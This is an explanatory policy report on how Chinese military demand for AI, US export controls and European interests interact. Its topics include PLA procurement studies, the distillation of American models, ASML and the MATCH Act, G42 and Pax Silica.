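The United States has defence treaties with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and Australia, and it keeps about 80,000 troops in Japan and South Korea alone. It has no such treaty with Taiwan, but a 1979 law commits it to supplying the island with defensive weapons. In December 2025 the Pentagon said in its annual report on China that the country's military was preparing for a possible attack on Taiwan and relying more on AI, according to FDD's *China’s Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025). The Pentagon wrote that it did not want to "strangle, dominate or humiliate" China, only to stop any country in the region from dominating the United States or its allies, as quoted in SCMP's *Pentagon says Chinese aircraft carriers, 6th-generation fighters make US ‘vulnerable’* (2025).

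China's policy of military-civil fusion makes it harder for American officials to treat a Chinese company as purely civilian. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present version in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, it is meant to let the armed forces draw on the whole economy, partly by making it easier for private companies to compete for military contracts. Beijing now uses the term less in public, although its goals for the defence industry seem much the same.

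The Pentagon report argued that these arrangements let China's armed forces build recent private-sector breakthroughs into military systems. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the report's list of military uses for language models included writing code for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and producing material for influence campaigns.

The American and Chinese armed forces both buy AI from private companies, but Washington worries that Chinese companies are less free to refuse. Anthropic suffered for turning down some of the Pentagon's intended uses, but it could argue its case in public. It is hard to imagine a Chinese developer doing the same.

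Many American officials also believe that leading in AI could decide the wider contest with China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips was no longer enough, and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". One argument for this is that AI can speed up AI research, so a lead of a few months might grow. If so, the theft of a training recipe would harm the United States far beyond the recipe's commercial value.

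Strict controls achieve much less if competitors will catch up within a year whatever governments do. The gap between the best closed and open models has been small so far, which supports the view that they will. But that gap mostly reflects years when people did nearly all AI research, so it is weak evidence of how quickly competitors would catch up once models do much of it.

### What China's armed forces have asked for

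The most detailed public evidence about Chinese military AI comes from the military's own purchasing notices. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. All three work at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Toner runs.

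They found the requests by searching a larger collection of procurement documents for keywords and having one of OpenAI's models judge whether each document concerned AI and translate the requests into English. The researchers then read a large subset, checking the original Chinese. They defined AI broadly, so the 9,000 requests include ones for robots, virtual-reality equipment and data collection as well as language models.

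The paper focuses on command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to detect ships and submarines, recover deleted data from phones, or generate deepfakes. Many of the requests seemed designed to weaken American advantages at sea and in space.

Most of the projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA was experimenting and published such specific requests partly to attract companies from outside the traditional arms industry.

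A request shows only what a buyer wants. The researchers could not tell whether the projects worked or whether military units adopted them, and they had no access to classified purchases, which may well include the most important ones. They chose not to count requests by type because many were vague or covered several tasks. The paper's examples are hard to check because the original documents are no longer online and are not cited individually.

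Contract awards are somewhat better evidence, because by then the military has chosen a supplier. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 AI-related awards from the same two years and focused on the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. But state companies and defence-linked institutes took 11 of the top 15 places.

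The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each, which is small compared with the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its military each year. McFaul and colleagues also say it is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused private companies to take part. Some may have done so only because they wanted the work.

### How far civilian know-how reaches the military

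There is good evidence that the PLA wants China's best civilian language models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models, from about six months of 2025. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe one procurement document for using DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, and another for a cyber training system capable of "intelligent attack".

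Two House committees published similar findings in November 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that a notice from May required four families of Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Kimi, to run on a military network with no internet connection. The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Z.AI's headquarters several times, but did not say what the visitors discussed. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

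DeepSeek and Alibaba publish model weights, so the PLA can download them as easily as a start-up in Berlin can, without needing military-civil fusion. It can also download American open models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the PLA had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta said this broke its terms of use.

Chinese military researchers also get some know-how directly from closed American models. In August 2026 Reuters reported on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents about distillation, most of them collected by an analyst at Jamestown. In one, researchers from a PLA intelligence and cyber unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could work inside military networks. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI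 models to train defence systems* (2026), also describes researchers at a university close to the weapons industry using Claude to produce training data for monitoring social media.

Not all of these examples show a transfer from the United States. In one, the National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, but the report does not identify the original model as American.

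The evidence therefore supports part of the American case well. The PLA can use what leading Chinese developers build, sometimes within months, so slowing those developers should slow the military somewhat. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody outside China has measured what the developers' models add to its forces. Many military tasks, such as recognising a ship in a photograph, need only a small model. Probasco and colleagues also warn that having the best models does not mean the American armed forces will be better at using AI than the PLA.

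The evidence for treating every Chinese AI company as a military supplier is much weaker. About 1,560 organisations won at least one of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues studied, which is a large number of suppliers but a small part of Chinese industry. The researchers recommend basing restrictions on evidence about particular organisations, so that harmless research partnerships can continue.

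### What European governments weigh differently

No European country has a military role in Asia comparable to America's. France has territories and troops in the Indian and Pacific oceans, and Britain and Germany sometimes send warships to the region, but for most European governments the nearest threat is Russia. A better Chinese targeting system worries them, but it would not threaten tens of thousands of their troops, as it would for America.

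European countries have more exports to China to lose than the United States does. In 2024 the EU sold China goods worth about €213 billion, while the United States sold it about $143 billion. China can retaliate against both, and Europe can also be hurt by disputes it did not start. When Washington extended its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China responded by restricting rare earth exports worldwide, which hurt European manufacturers too.

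The EU's 27 national governments make their own security decisions, and they disagree about China. Lithuania has faced Chinese trade restrictions since it let Taiwan open a representative office in 2021, while Hungary has spent years trying to attract Chinese car and battery factories. The EU has a common list of dual-use goods that need an export licence, but each country decides whether to grant one. *Transatlantic Cooperation on AI and National Security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) quotes member states insisting that the European Commission "has no role to play" in export controls.

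European research policy is open by default. The Commission's usual phrase is "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", and Horizon Europe normally requires the people it funds to make their papers free to read. Openness is partly a matter of principle, but it also suits a region with few frontier developers. The Commission now considers considerably more restriction necessary than it once did, and has excluded Chinese institutions from much of Horizon.

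Finally, Europeans fear depending on the United States. Calcara and Meyers put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at four per cent. They think Washington treats its allies mainly as "export destinations", and note that any American restriction might change in the next deal with Beijing. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models is a recent example of Europeans losing access without being consulted.

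Europe's response to Russia helps test these explanations. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the same 27 governments quickly agreed on strict export controls and drew up a list of the most sensitive goods with the United States. Divided institutions therefore do not prevent strict controls when governments agree on the threat. However, the EU sold Russia only about €89 billion of goods in 2021, less than half of what it sells China, so the Russian controls also cost it less. The comparison therefore does not show whether Europe was stricter with Russia because it feared Russia more or because it had less trade to lose.

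### ASML and who pays for American controls

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. It is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used to make the most advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. In 2023 it also began requiring licences to export some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines.

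Washington has a powerful threat in its foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made entirely abroad if their makers used American technology or software. The Dutch company ASML relies on American parts, including light sources from a subsidiary in California. Calcara and Meyers cite reports that the Biden administration proposed using the rule against the Netherlands unless it restricted more exports to China.

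Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would make the threat explicit. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), the bill covers immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, and support for machines already in China. Allies would have 150 days to bring their controls into line. If they did not, the United States would restrict their companies itself.

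The limit on support is aimed at know-how. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, and the engineers who do it learn much of their skill on the job. Without ASML's engineers, a Chinese factory would struggle to keep its machines working well. But the limit would come after some of that know-how had already reached China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, though it had not yet produced working chips.

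The cost would fall heavily on one Dutch company, ASML. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of its sales are at risk. ASML's worldwide sales in 2025 were about €33 billion. If the controls worked, the main benefit would be a weaker Chinese military, which matters most to the United States and its Asian allies.

Some European policymakers suspect that Washington also wants to help American toolmakers. Calcara and Meyers note that some of those companies regularly received licences to sell to China while the Dutch government applied strict controls to ASML. American officials could reply that China's share of ASML's revenue kept rising. American toolmakers also have a fair complaint. Since 2022, US rules have stopped their engineers from servicing the most advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and the companies want ASML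 to face the same limit. Their motive is commercial, but that doesn't make the security argument wrong, since a ban on American engineers achieves little if Dutch ones can take their place.

The Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 26 November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop it. The Dutch would consider countermeasures if the bill passed, according to a Reuters report cited in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). In December negotiators in Congress added the act to the annual defence bill, which both chambers still had to vote on, according to a Swedish report (Techkoll, 2026, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag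 innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*).

### Partners as possible routes to China

Washington often worries about where technology will go after it reaches a partner. Smugglers have moved American chips to China through third countries, and a foreign data centre can let a Chinese customer use a model or copy its weights. The same concern led to the country tiers in the abandoned AI Diffusion Framework.

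The clearest example is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. G42 had used equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In January 2024 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. The company denied wrongdoing, and by February its investment fund had reportedly sold its Chinese holdings.

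In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a board seat. The companies negotiated the deal in close consultation with the U.S. and Emirati governments and signed a separate agreement on security. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment, according to the *New York Times*, and to run its services on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that a later phase could involve sending model weights to the Emirates, and that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London if it broke its promises.

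An ordinary export licence would have set conditions on particular goods. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 gave Washington influence over G42's other suppliers and partners as well. But it made Microsoft responsible for policing a company it had just invested in, and the full terms are not public.

Since then Washington has trusted G42 with much more. In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced a huge data-centre campus that G42 would build. That November the Commerce Department allowed G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Microsoft said the same month that it would spend $15.2 billion in the Emirates between 2023 and 2029, including its stake in G42.

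In less than two years, G42 went from a company that a leading congressman wanted to restrict to an approved buyer of chips that the United States will not sell to China. Its break with Chinese suppliers may have earned Washington's trust. The Emirates had also promised to invest very large sums in the United States, which gave the administration another reason to approve the sales. Without a public audit of G42's compliance, outsiders cannot tell how much each factor influenced the decision.

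### Where Washington has been the looser side

American policy on chip exports to China changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026. Chips matter to the transfer of know-how because engineers need them to practise large training runs. The decisions also show what Washington values besides security.

| Date | US decision | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits | Tighter |
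| July 2025 | Agreed to allow H20 sales again, reportedly for 15 per cent of the revenue | Looser |
| September 2025 | Extended Entity List restrictions to affiliates | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule during a trade truce | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announced that it would allow sales of the H200, for a 25 per cent fee | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limited Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres | Tighter |

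Calcara and Meyers estimate that the H200 has about six times the processing performance of the H20. They describe American policy as divided between denying technology to rivals, strengthening American industry and making deals. The fees are hard to explain on security grounds alone, because giving the Treasury a quarter of the price does not make a chip that helps the PLA any safer.

The administration's strategic argument for selling chips to China is that Chinese companies that rely on Nvidia have less reason to buy from Huawei, and that the revenue pays for American research. Beijing seems to take this argument seriously, since in 2025 it told large Chinese companies to avoid some of Nvidia's chips. Washington also had to consider China's control over rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

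McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of PLA requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. In May 2025, for instance, a PLA laboratory requested 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which the United States had already banned from sale to China, to use with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Sixteen chips are far too few to train a frontier model but enough to adapt and run a smaller one. McFaul and Bresnick cannot say how much of the requested hardware the PLA received.

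The administration also reportedly decided not to put DeepSeek on the Entity List, despite accusing it of copying American models. Congress has often wanted stricter rules than the president, so there have been at least two policies in Washington at once. According to Techkoll, the December defence bill also contains the AI Overwatch Act, which its sponsors wrote to give Congress a say over sales of advanced AI chips to China.

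### Where Europeans have been strict

The EU has been strict mainly about whom it funds and who may buy its companies, as the Horizon Europe exclusions and the new screening law show. It has been less strict about what those companies sell or where they invest.

Russia can block additions to the Wassenaar list, so the Netherlands, Spain, Germany and Lithuania have adopted their own national lists covering technologies such as advanced semiconductors and quantum computers. A company in one of these countries may need a licence that a competitor elsewhere in the EU does not.

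In the most forceful European intervention, the Dutch government used a 1952 law on 30 September 2025 to give itself the power to block or reverse major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. The minister feared that the company's management would move technological knowledge and production capacity out of Europe. The government left the ownership unchanged, although Calcara and Meyers describe the intervention as an order to sell a factory.

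China responded by stopping exports of Nexperia chips from its Chinese factory. The chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers around the world depend on them, and some had to cut production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. After this, a European government might hesitate to issue a similar order, even when it believes that know-how is going abroad.

Nexperia is also an awkward example of Europe being strict independently of Washington. Dutch court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch months earlier that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave if the company wanted to avoid US restrictions. The Dutch government said it had acted on its own evidence of mismanagement. Both the American warning and this evidence may have influenced the decision, and the Dutch limits on ASML raise much the same question about how independently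 the Dutch acted.

### What the joint agreements require

The main new agreement is Pax Silica, which the United States launched at a summit in December 2025. Digital Policy Alert records that ten more countries signed in June 2026. The European Commission signed for the EU the same week, promising to work with partners on AI and supply chain security (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

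The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with the need for reliable supply chains and trustworthy AI systems. When the State Department launched the initiative, it also listed protecting sensitive technology from "countries of concern" as an aim. But Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* describes the agreement as a declaration of intent, not a binding treaty. A member that licensed a sensitive training method to a Chinese company might annoy Washington, but it would break no law except its own export law, if one applied.

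The EU presents its membership of Pax Silica mainly as a way to depend less on others. CADE's *EU joins Pax Silica declaration on AI and chip supply chains* notes that the Commission signed shortly after adopting measures to strengthen Europe's own chips, cloud computing and AI. At the same summit, the United States promoted a separate declaration favouring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, and nearly three dozen countries signed it, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). That declaration concerns how governments regulate AI at home, so it does little to stop know-how from leaking.

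The EU–US trade statement of August 2025 contains a more specific promise. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to prevent technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States would try to make those exports easier. This statement is not binding either, but it gives Washington something clear to ask of Europeans who want chips.

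Under President Biden, the United States and the EU discussed such matters in the Trade and Technology Council, which Calcara and Meyers doubt will return in its old form. A planned EU–US technology dialogue could take over some of its work. The dialogue would commit its members only to talk, so any new limit on know-how would still need a law or a licensing decision on each side. It could still be useful if American officials used it to warn their partners before acting. Calcara and Meyers recommend regular talks for this reason. They also recommend joint planning for Chinese retaliation, which neither the Dutch nor the Americans seem to have prepared for adequately in 2025.
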